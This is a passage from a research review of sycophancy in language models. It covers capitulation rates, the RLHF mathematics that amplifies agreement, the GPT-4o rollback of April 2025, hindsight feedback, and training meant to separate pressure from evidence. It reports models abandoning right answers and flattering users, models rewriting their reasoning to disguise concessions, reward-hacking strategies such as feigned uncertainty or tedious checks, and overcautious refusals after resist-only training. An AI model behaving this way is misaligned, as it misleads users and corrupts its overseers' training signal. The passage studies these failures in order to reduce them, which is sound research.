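The length of a challenge made little difference on average. One-sentence challenges overturned 48.4% of right answers, and ten-sentence challenges 50.2%. The subject mattered much more. Models gave up 20.9% of their right answers in elementary mathematics, but 62.6% on global facts and 80.8% on moral disputes. A model can find the flaw in a false calculation by redoing it, but a false argument about a fact may contain no visible flaw.

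Nikeghbal and colleagues also told each model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. This raised the rate for every model, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5 4B. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model tends to keep an answer it recognises as its own. The same tendency may lead a model to abandon a right answer when it is told that it wrote the opposing argument.

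In another test, the researchers swapped arguments between models. The model being challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in the results, and the model that wrote the argument explained 12.0%. The models whose answers were hardest to overturn also tended to write the most effective false arguments. GPT-5.1 was among the hardest to overturn, and it wrote 24.4% of the arguments in a set chosen for overturning the most models.

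Switching answers after a plausible argument isn't always capitulation, but Llama 3.1 8B switched after almost any argument. Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only right answers, so their results don't include the correction rate that Lee's rule requires. A model that abandons few right answers might also keep its wrong answers when given good arguments.

### Comparing two answers side by side

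In SycEval, Fanous and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rebuttals. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, instead found questions that two models had independently answered differently. They then gave one model the other's answer and reasoning, either as a user's rebuttal or alongside its own answer with a request to pick the better one. They used eight models released between July 2024 and April 2025.

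About half of the initial answers were right, and whenever the challenged model was wrong, the opposing answer was right. The average rates are therefore enough to calculate a break-even accuracy for each format.

| How the opposing answer arrived | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, for the model to judge | 31% | 56% | 64% |
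| As a rebuttal with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 60% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 55% |

The models generally abandoned fewer right answers when they compared the answers side by side than when they faced a rebuttal, though GPT-4o mini (July 2024) abandoned more. Given the same reasoning in both cases, Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% of its right answers after a rebuttal and 43.4% in a side-by-side comparison. The models also corrected fewer wrong answers in side-by-side comparisons, but the drop in abandoned right answers more than made up for that.

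The last row of the table is the most worrying. "The answer should be C" gives no reason, yet models adopted the new answer far more often after reading it than after reading a complete argument for that answer. When Kim and Khashabi supplied a bare answer in neutral language and asked the model to assess it alongside its earlier analysis, models abandoned only 16% of their right answers. Models may have given in to the blunt sentence partly because they took it as an instruction. They seldom apologised when they gave in, but tended to alter or discard their earlier reasoning to fit the new answer, which could make a concession look like a considered change of mind.

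Kim and Khashabi suggest that users who want to correct a model should start a new session and ask it to compare the two answers. That works well for an exam question, where it doesn't matter who proposed which answer. In the bicycle dispute it would discard useful evidence, because the owner's word is the main reason to take "English" seriously. The user could instead write, "The frame's owner says English, but a general guide suggests Italian. Which is more likely?" This wording tells the model where each answer came from and removes the pressure to agree with the person asking.

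### Pressure over many turns

Most of these experiments stop after one or two objections, but in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) kept going for twenty turns. Without offering any evidence, they tried to persuade models that the Earth is flat, that 2 + 2 = 5, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. In some messages they appealed to friendship or partnership, and in others they argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything.

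The study tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. All of the earlier models gave in, usually within three to eight turns. The later group included Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Some models in this group resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked before, but the arguments about knowledge still succeeded. A model would first concede that its confidence came only from patterns in its training data, then withdraw the claim itself a few turns later.

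Sokol and colleagues ran each dialogue five times and recorded a failure at a given turn if the model endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment at that turn in any run. Their results therefore show that each model can be made to fail, but not how often it would fail with an ordinary user.

The models still made a clear reasoning mistake. If training on text makes knowledge impossible, it does so for every claim equally and gives no reason to prefer a flat Earth to a round one. An assistant can admit that it has never handled a bicycle and still maintain that the drive-side cup of an Italian shell unscrews anticlockwise.

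Sokol and colleagues can't say what made the newer models firmer, but they point to changes that developers have described. OpenAI reports training GPT-5 (August 2025) to be less sycophantic. Anthropic tested its 4.5 models (late 2025) for sycophancy over several turns, and for Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) it created training data specifically to reduce sycophancy when users push back.

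## What human-preference training rewards in a dispute

In RLHF, raters compare replies and the model learns to write the kind they choose. If raters tend to choose replies that give way to the user, the model will learn to give way more often, even if nobody intended it. A developer who later trains the model to stand firm may be undoing this effect.

### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a developer shows raters the bicycle dispute up to the user's "No, it's English", followed by two possible replies, one that concedes and one that stands by the assistant's original answer. The raters don't know the threading, so they pick whichever reply seems better.

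The reward model has to turn many such choices into a score for each reply. It usually does this with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. If replies A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred to another if their rewards are equal, 69% if its reward is 0.8 higher, and 88% if its reward is 2 higher. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. If 69% of raters prefer conceding to holding a position, conceding ends up with a reward 0.8 higher. The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change them.

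The reward formula depends on raters' preferences and has no term for truth, so a concession earns a high reward if raters like it, whether because it is correct, because it is polite, or because they share the user's belief.

### From a reward to behaviour

The developer then trains the model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model it started as, known as the base policy. The usual objective is to maximise

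average reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ base policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the model's replies have moved from their original values, and β sets how much that counts. A small β allows large changes. The ideal solution is

trained policy ∝ base policy × exp(reward ÷ β)

Training multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Real training algorithms only approximate this.

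In an invented example with β = 0.5, the assistant concedes in 30% of disputes before training, holds its position in 60% and proposes a check in 10%. Raters who see only the conversation give these replies average rewards of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.4 respectively.

| Reply | Before training | Reward | Weight | Before × weight | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 30% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 66% |
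| Hold | 60% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 27% |
| Propose a check | 10% | 0.4 | 2.23 | 0.22 | 7% |

The model concedes more than twice as often. Checks become rarer, even though raters preferred them to the model holding its position, because their weight of 2.23 is below the average of 3.33. With β = 0.2, the model would concede about 95% of the time.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a different team from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, worked out when this kind of training makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often. Suppose the user is wrong, and let A be 1 for a reply that agrees with the user and 0 for any other reply. Then

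change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(reward ÷ β)) ÷ Z

Z is the average weight, and both Z and the covariance are calculated over the base policy's replies. The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so 0.5 here is 2 in the paper. The covariance is positive when agreeing replies tend to have higher weights than the rest. In the example, conceding has a weight of 7.39 and the other replies average 1.60, so agreement rises.

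With light training, agreement rises if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than the others. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. In the example, the averages are 1.0 and 0.23.

This rule can fail under heavier training, because the exponential gives so much weight to rare replies with very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while one correction in twenty scores 3 and the rest score 0. Corrections average only 0.15, and training at β = 1 increases agreement. With heavier training, at β = 0.5, the few high-scoring corrections get enough weight that agreement falls.

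The base policy matters too. If it almost never agrees with a particular false claim, training has very little agreement to amplify.

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters accurately, the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing reply, averaged over all the pairs compared. Strong preferences therefore count for more than mild ones. For example, if raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. Yet the average log odds are slightly negative, so agreement gets the lower reward on average. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of training just by counting how often agreement wins.

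Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, since people with a false belief tend to prefer a reply that agrees with them. A clear example of someone rating a reply to their own prompt would be a user who clicks the thumbs-down button after an argument about threading.

Three public reward models scored replies to prompts that contained either a user's tentative suggestion or the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each prompt had 64 replies generated under instructions to side with the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the rate was slightly higher for the challenge than for the suggestion.

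They then had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. The reward models may have been responding partly to style, because instructions to support the user could also produce a more encouraging tone. On most prompts the gap favoured correction, so training on preferences doesn't push towards capitulation on every prompt.

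### A penalty for agreement

If agreement is rising because of the reward, the developer can subtract something from the reward for agreeing. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops the rise:

penalty = β × ln(average weight of agreeing replies ÷ average weight of other replies)

The penalty is zero if this comes out negative. In the example, the penalty is 0.5 × ln(7.39 ÷ 1.60), or about 0.77, which lowers the reward for conceding from 1.0 to 0.23. The trained assistant then concedes in 30% of disputes, as it did before training. It holds its position in 56% and proposes a check in 14%. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the base policy, this one stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

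The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so during training the developer needs an answer key and a reliable way to detect agreement. That is feasible for exam questions. Applying the penalty to every dispute over a bicycle frame would also discourage the assistant from conceding to owners who are right. The penalty also does not change the original 30%, however much of that was capitulation.

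Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They point to an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing among several replies. It is still unclear whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public preference data and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used these features to predict which reply the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen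 by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. The brief correction gave no explanation, so this may partly reflect higher scores for fuller answers. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

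Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters weren't users defending their own misconceptions, but they had no internet access and couldn't always tell which reply was right.

Training on these rewards had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds decreased when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Some kinds increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed to it.

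Newer evidence suggests that raters favor agreement less strongly than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public preference datasets and separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. The table shows how often the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable.

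| Kind of claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because the user was right. The differences between datasets also suggest that it matters who the raters are and what the developer asks them. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruits people in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even warranted agreement could teach a model that agreeing is generally rewarded, but they didn't train any models on these preferences, so they couldn't test this.

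### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the public release of a sycophantic model. An update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model's responses were too agreeable. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

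The company believes several changes in the update combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. These users were rating replies to their own messages, and Shapira and colleagues suspect this arrangement produces the most bias.

The model had done well in OpenAI's tests before the release and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company went by the users' reactions, which were in effect a measure of the same immediate approval the model had been trained on.

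OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The episode fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gave no results for the clicks alone. The faults it described also involved flattery and emotional validation more than factual disputes.

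### Rating after the truth is known

If an assistant wrongly agrees that a bicycle's bottom bracket shell has English threading, the user may be pleased until the new cups slip through the shell, which is Italian. A rating given after the outcome is known, called hindsight feedback, can be more useful. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested hindsight feedback mainly on shopping advice.

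In one experiment, only the chatbot could see the features of three products. A larger language model played the customer, asked questions and decided what to buy. In ordinary RLHF, this model rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, while in the hindsight version it first learned how the purchase had turned out. With immediate ratings, the customer's satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of them had it.

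Liang and colleagues then tested both versions with 200 people. Satisfaction straight after the conversation was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for ordinary RLHF and 3.69 for the hindsight version. Once people learned whether their purchase met their requirements, satisfaction with ordinary RLHF fell to 2.65, while satisfaction with the hindsight version barely changed, at 3.71. The rate of regret was 64% for ordinary RLHF and 23% for the hindsight version.

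These customers were asking for advice, not disputing a fact. The difference was small on a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after ordinary RLHF and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

Suppose the raters in the invented example wait to score the responses until someone has looked at the threads. Over many disputes, their average scores are now 0.4 for conceding, 0.5 for holding and 0.9 for proposing a check. With β still at 0.5, the results are very different.

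| Reply | Before training | After training on immediate ratings | After training on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 30% | 66% | 23% |
| Hold | 60% | 27% | 56% |
| Propose a check | 10% | 7% | 21% |

Checks are rated far higher than the other replies but are still the least common, because the assistant rarely proposed them before training. A developer could first train the model on written examples of good checks. If that changed the starting rates to 25% conceding, 45% holding and 30% checking, training on the same hindsight ratings would raise checking to about 50%.

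Ratings given in hindsight can be unfair to a single reply. An assistant that sensibly keeps the answer "Italian" after the user challenges it without evidence will get a bad rating if the frame turns out to be English. Over many similar disputes this bad luck averages out, and the reply that best fits the evidence gets the highest ratings overall. This works only if the disputes are realistic, because a model trained on users who are nearly always wrong will learn to ignore them.

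Later work offers other ways to delay or improve the rating. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training models to predict events and rewarding them according to what later happened. This could suit disputes about breaking news, such as the reported capture of a president. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) reports that a model may learn more from feedback based on using a web interface than from feedback based on reading the interface's code.

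### How to train each response

What raters see, when they rate and what the developer tells them can each favour a different response.

| To encourage | Raters see | They rate | The developer tells them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding | Only the conversation | Immediately | Choose the reply the user would prefer |
| Holding | The answer key, in disputes where the assistant was right | With the key in front of them | Mark down any change of answer |
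| Proposing a check | What the user did next and how it turned out | After the outcome | Reward a good outcome, minus the cost of the check |

Developers can also write preference pairs that teach a model when to stand firm and when to update, or base the reward on a debate between models. But neither Liang and colleagues nor the later studies trained a model to propose checks when a user disputes a fact, and the designs below may not have been tested in any published experiment.

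Waiting for real users to measure their bicycles would be slow, so a developer would probably simulate the users. The simulation should set the threading before the conversation starts and use the same probabilities as the earlier Bayesian calculation. Of the frames whose owners say "English", 56% will then be English, so the model can learn how much to trust an owner's claim. If the assistant suggests measuring the shell, the simulated user reports a width that indicates the correct standard 90% of the time.

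The reward could be 1 if the user orders the right part and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 for the effort of any check. If the user follows the assistant's advice, the average rewards are as follows.

| Reply to "No, it's English" | Chance of the right part | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | 56% | 0.56 |
| Hold | 44% | 0.44 |
| Suggest measuring the shell | 90% | 0.80 |
| Suggest counting the threads per inch | 56% | 0.46 |

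Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even when the model being trained generates them, because what the model tells the user can't change those outcomes. This removes the incentive to mislead, but errors in the simulation remain. For example, a simulator that gives every old Italian bicycle frame Italian threads would teach the assistant that owners who say their threads are English are always wrong.

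A simulated user who knows the answer may also reveal it. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used a simulated teacher who knew the solution, and automatic checks flagged a leak in only 0.3% of cases. Those checks looked for a revealed solution, so they might miss a subtler clue, such as simulated users sounding more confident when they are right.

The developer must also decide whether to rate each reply or the whole conversation. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) describes both options and notes that a single rating at the end reduces many turns to one outcome. A good check could then be rated poorly because of a mistake two messages later. Rating each reply avoids this, but only if the raters already know what the check found, since otherwise they will again be judging which reply sounds best.

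### Rubrics

A developer can also give raters, or a language model acting as judge, a written list of criteria called a rubric. Vague criteria can accidentally encourage capitulation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

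They then trained a small Llama model with 20 pairs of rubrics, where one rubric in each pair promoted a value and the other promoted its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 pairs. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

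A rubric for factual disputes could include more specific questions. Does the reply give the assistant's current answer and how sure it is? Does it name a check the user can do and explain what each result would mean? Would the result differ depending on which claim is true? Only a rater who knows the usual widths of Italian and English shells can answer the last question, so the developer should supply them. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, suggests asking raters what is wrong with a reply instead of which reply is better, but raters would still need the widths to notice a useless check.

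### How a model could exploit these rewards

A model trained on immediate approval can raise its score by agreeing with everyone. It can also make its concessions sound thoughtful, so that a rater mistakes giving in for careful reconsideration. If the model is instead rewarded for holding its answer, and the training disputes include only users who are wrong, it can earn full marks by never changing an answer, even when a user offers evidence such as the stamp on the cup.

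If the developer rewards every check the assistant proposes, the assistant will propose one every time, including when a user asks whether the Earth is flat. A penalty for each check discourages this. In the basement dispute, where the assistant was 97% sure, giving its answer gets an average reward of 0.97, while proposing a check too weak to change the answer gets 0.87. If the developer sets the penalty too low, the assistant will waste users' time on checks that barely help.

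A bonus also encourages easy checks that reveal nothing. Counting the threads per inch sounds expert and may impress a rater who doesn't know that both standards have 24. The outcome-based reward for this check is low on average, but a single trial can mislead because the user still orders the right part 56% of the time. The developer can expose the problem more directly by simulating the check on both an Italian frame and an English one, and giving it no credit if the results are the same.

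Rewarding improvement is also risky. An assistant that gets more reward when a check changes the user's mind could start with a poor answer, or pretend to be unsure, so that the check seems to achieve more. Rewarding the final outcome instead removes that incentive.

An assistant could also avoid complaints by proposing a check so tedious that the user gives up and never replies. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) includes instructions for scoring users' reactions, which treat silence, hedging and thanks for the effort as unclear. That is sensible for a single conversation, since silence could mean anything. But if the developer drops all unclear cases from training, the assistant isn't penalized for abandoned checks. Some simulated users should therefore refuse the check, misread the ruler or give up halfway, and the assistant should still be scored on the part they order.

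## Training a model to yield to evidence and not to pressure

Rewarding a model for keeping its answers can teach it to resist evidence as well as pressure. Attempts to teach it to resist only pressure have had mixed results. Much depends on what the model learns from its training data about the person who objects.

### Practising both resistance and acceptance

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes an early attempt called Persuasion-Balanced Training. The training data came from two small language models discussing trivia questions. Each model first answered alone, because otherwise the second tended to copy the first. The models then took turns writing several alternative replies, following instructions either to persuade (by logic, emotion or credibility) or to respond (by giving way or resisting). The discussion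 continued separately from each reply, so a single question produced a tree of up to four turns.

The researchers, who knew the right answers, gave a reply one point if its answer was right, plus every point earned by the replies that followed from it. Suppose a model has named the right painter and its partner objects. If the model keeps its answer and two more right answers follow, that reply scores 3. If it gives in and only wrong answers follow, that reply scores 0. When the partner is right, giving in scores higher.

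The researchers then used pairs of alternatives with different scores as training examples for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely without a separate reward model. Examples of justified resistance were more common, so they discarded some to balance the two kinds. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind.

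The test dialogues were balanced too. In half of them the model's answer was right and the objection was wrong, and in the other half the answer was wrong and the objection was right.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right answers kept | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong answers corrected | Llama 3.1 70B: right answers kept | Llama 3.1 70B: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
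| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training doubled the share of right answers that the 8B model kept, but cut its corrections of wrong answers by two thirds. It didn't make the 70B model firmer, and in some runs that model began refusing to answer questions. Accept-only training made the 70B model easier to talk out of right answers. Balanced training made both models better at keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. The reply "I don't think so. Are you sure?" cut the 70B model's accuracy from 73% to 40% before training, but had almost no effect after balanced training.

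Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then looked at what made the trained 8B model switch answers. They could predict its decision about 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave its own answer and the other one alone. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. Deciding this way works well for trivia, because a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. It would work less well for the bicycle, because a model that judges "English" only by how plausible it is for a 1970s Italian frame leaves out what the owner knows.

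### When firmness makes a model stubborn

Balanced data don't always give such a clean result. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, true-or-false claims and algebra.

When a model's first answer was right, the user named a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the model received a short reference note supporting the right one. The researchers measured how often models caved to the pressure and how often they used the evidence to correct themselves. Before training, the average cave rate ranged from 17.1% for Qwen3 to 73.6% for Llama 3.2, and the average correction rate ranged from 53.7% to 64.1%.

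They then used DPO to train each model in three ways: to keep right answers under pressure, to correct wrong answers when given evidence, or to do both. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1, in percentage points. A lower cave rate and a higher correction rate are better.

| Questions | Cave rate, pressure training | Correction rate, pressure training | Cave rate, joint training | Correction rate, joint training |
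|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| True-or-false claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training against pressure had its worst results on true-or-false claims, where it lowered the cave rate by 32.9 points but the correction rate by 53.7 points. When the user presented the same note as their own opinion, the correction rate fell by 48.9 points. A true-or-false question has only one alternative answer, so a model that learns not to switch to it under pressure may also fail to switch when it should. On obscure facts, the same training improved both rates.

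Training only on evidence could cause the opposite problem. On algebra, it raised Llama 3.1's correction rate by 15.0 points but also raised its cave rate by 11.7 points.

Joint training improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 combinations of model and question type. In the other seven, it improved one measure and worsened another. Qwen3 did worst, perhaps because it had seldom given in before training. Training it only against pressure raised its cave rate on all four kinds of question, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Reply length may account for some of the trade-off in tests like these, since Lee found that short replies suppress corrections more than they suppress capitulation.

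Ma and colleagues also estimated how much each neuron contributed to the shift in a model's answer under pressure and under evidence. For the misconception questions, the two sets of 50 neurons that contributed most shared between 32 and 45, depending on the model. Two random sets of 50 would usually share none. Training that weakens a model's response to pressure is therefore likely to affect neurons that also contribute to its response to evidence.

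The two responses didn't overlap completely, so the researchers tried to separate them by adjusting the models' internal activity directly. They counted how many of 36 settings increased corrections without increasing capitulation. Removing the part that the two responses shared raised the count from 5 to 10, but the method still failed in most settings.

The notes always supported the right answer, so a model that believed every note would have received a perfect score for updating. The results show how readily these models accept evidence, but not whether they can tell good evidence from bad.

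### Misweighted evidence or a bid for approval?

If a model handles pressure and evidence with many of the same mechanisms, it may give in because it misjudges how much weight a claim deserves. Shapira and colleagues compared users' false claims with the same claims from other sources, and they argue for this explanation over the common one that the model is seeking approval.

In one test, two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) answered exam questions. All four followed a false claim more often when it came from a professor, a textbook or several independent experts than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. In another test, the user backed one wrong answer and a more credible source backed another. When the models changed their answer, they usually sided with the source.

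The researchers then varied who would see the reply. In one condition the user would see it and could respond, and in the other only an independent grader would see it. A model trying to please the user should agree more in the first condition, but the user's false claim had about the same effect in both. The models did notice who would see the reply, since they used that information on a separate task that awarded points only if the user received the message.

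This is good evidence against a deliberate bid for approval during the conversation. Ma and colleagues provide some more, because all four of their models corrected fewer answers when the reference note was presented as the user's own opinion. But approval could still explain where the habit came from, since RLHF rewards agreement on many prompts and a model could keep agreeing even when no user is watching. The instructions in both audience conditions also said that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any motive to please. And the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

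The two views can both be partly right, since one is about how the model learned to agree and the other is about how it handles a claim now. They suggest different remedies. Removing the reward for agreement addresses the cause in training, but it doesn't teach an assistant how much more weight to give an owner's word than a stranger's.

Misweighting also explains why a less sycophantic model may not have better judgment. Shapira and colleagues gave models equal numbers of right and wrong claims that contradicted their answers, and measured how often the models adopted them.

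| Model | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted a credible source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected most claims from experts, textbooks and tools, including claims that would have corrected its mistakes. It was only 6 points more likely to follow a credible source than a user. Opus 5 might just have been surer of its answers, so the researchers also changed one model at a time. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less willing to follow other sources, which the instructions didn't mention.

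In the final test, the researchers set 1,000 weights to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, about one in ten million. They chose weights that seemed to contribute to giving in to users and left alone those that mattered for ordinary answers. The models then gave in less, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and their performance on general tasks barely changed. But they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, even though the researchers had not used such corrections to choose the weights.

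When the researchers chose weights again using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. The two behaviours therefore share some but not all of their weights, so training may be able to separate them.

### Teaching a model how far to trust a source

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, argue that the trade-off arises because the preferred reply in the usual training data depends on whether the other side gives a reason, but never on whether that side is reliable. A model can therefore learn only to defer more or to defer less. To show this, they trained Qwen2.5 7B with increasing emphasis on updating. As that emphasis increased, the model's acceptance of a reliable source rose from 0% to 97%, while its rejection of a source no better than a coin flip fell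 from 85% to 0%. The untrained model had accepted the reliable source 67% of the time and rejected the unreliable one 52% of the time, so this training reduced its existing ability to tell the two apart.

The proposed remedy is to state the source's reliability in the training examples. Each question has two possible answers. The model has confidence *p* in one of them, and a source that is right with probability *r* gives the other. By Bayes' rule, the model should switch only when *r* is greater than *p*. If the source is right 75% of the time, the model should give up an answer it holds with 70% confidence but keep one it holds with 80% confidence.

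After preference training on such examples, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, compared with 64% before. It required more reliability to change its answer when it was more confident, though its threshold was about 0.1 too high. Prestige also influenced it less. When a "senior expert" with a stated accuracy of 50% disagreed, it kept its answer 85% of the time, up from 44%. Training the model only to imitate the right decisions, with no rejected replies for contrast, didn't work.

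Training also made the model more gullible about sources' claims of their own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted such a claim, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. A user could exploit this by writing, "I'm right 95% of the time about bottom brackets." Most users don't give a figure, so an assistant would have to estimate one, as it did for the self-described mechanic.

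Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, instead gave separate rewards for resisting pressure and for following evidence. For each question, they prepared two passages of evidence supporting opposite answers and recorded the model's conclusion from each one without pressure. They then added a user who claimed authority and insisted on one answer. The model earned more reward for staying close to the conclusion it had reached from the same passage alone, so it could lose reward by following the user or by ignoring a change of evidence.

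Training reduced sycophancy in all five models tested. It also helped against kinds of pressure not included in the training, by up to 17 points on prompts that hinted at an answer. But the reward gives the user's word no weight. A model trained on the bicycle dispute would learn to treat the owner's "It's English" as pressure, when it should treat the statement as evidence that lowers the odds of Italian threading by a factor of 3.

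Developers can also intervene without training. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a method that has the model identify which words express pressure and which carry information, then reduces its attention to the former and increases its attention to the latter. Averaged over five models, the method cut yielding to pressure by 18.8 points compared with the strongest alternative. It also raised updating by 5.5 points when a user's wrong claim appeared alongside evidence against the model's answer, so making a model firmer need not make it update less.

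### Consistency training

Another approach uses the model's own answers as the training target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, recorded a model's reply to a plain question. They then added a user's preference for a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trained the model to give the same reply. A second version trains the model's internal activity, rather than its words, to match across the two prompts.

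Both versions helped the models avoid the user's wrong suggestion. Gemma 3 27B avoided it 67.8% of the time before training and about 80% after either version. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86.0% to 89.2% with the first version and 86.7% with the second. General accuracy changed by less than three points in each case. Training Gemini on replies from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of its own cut its general accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

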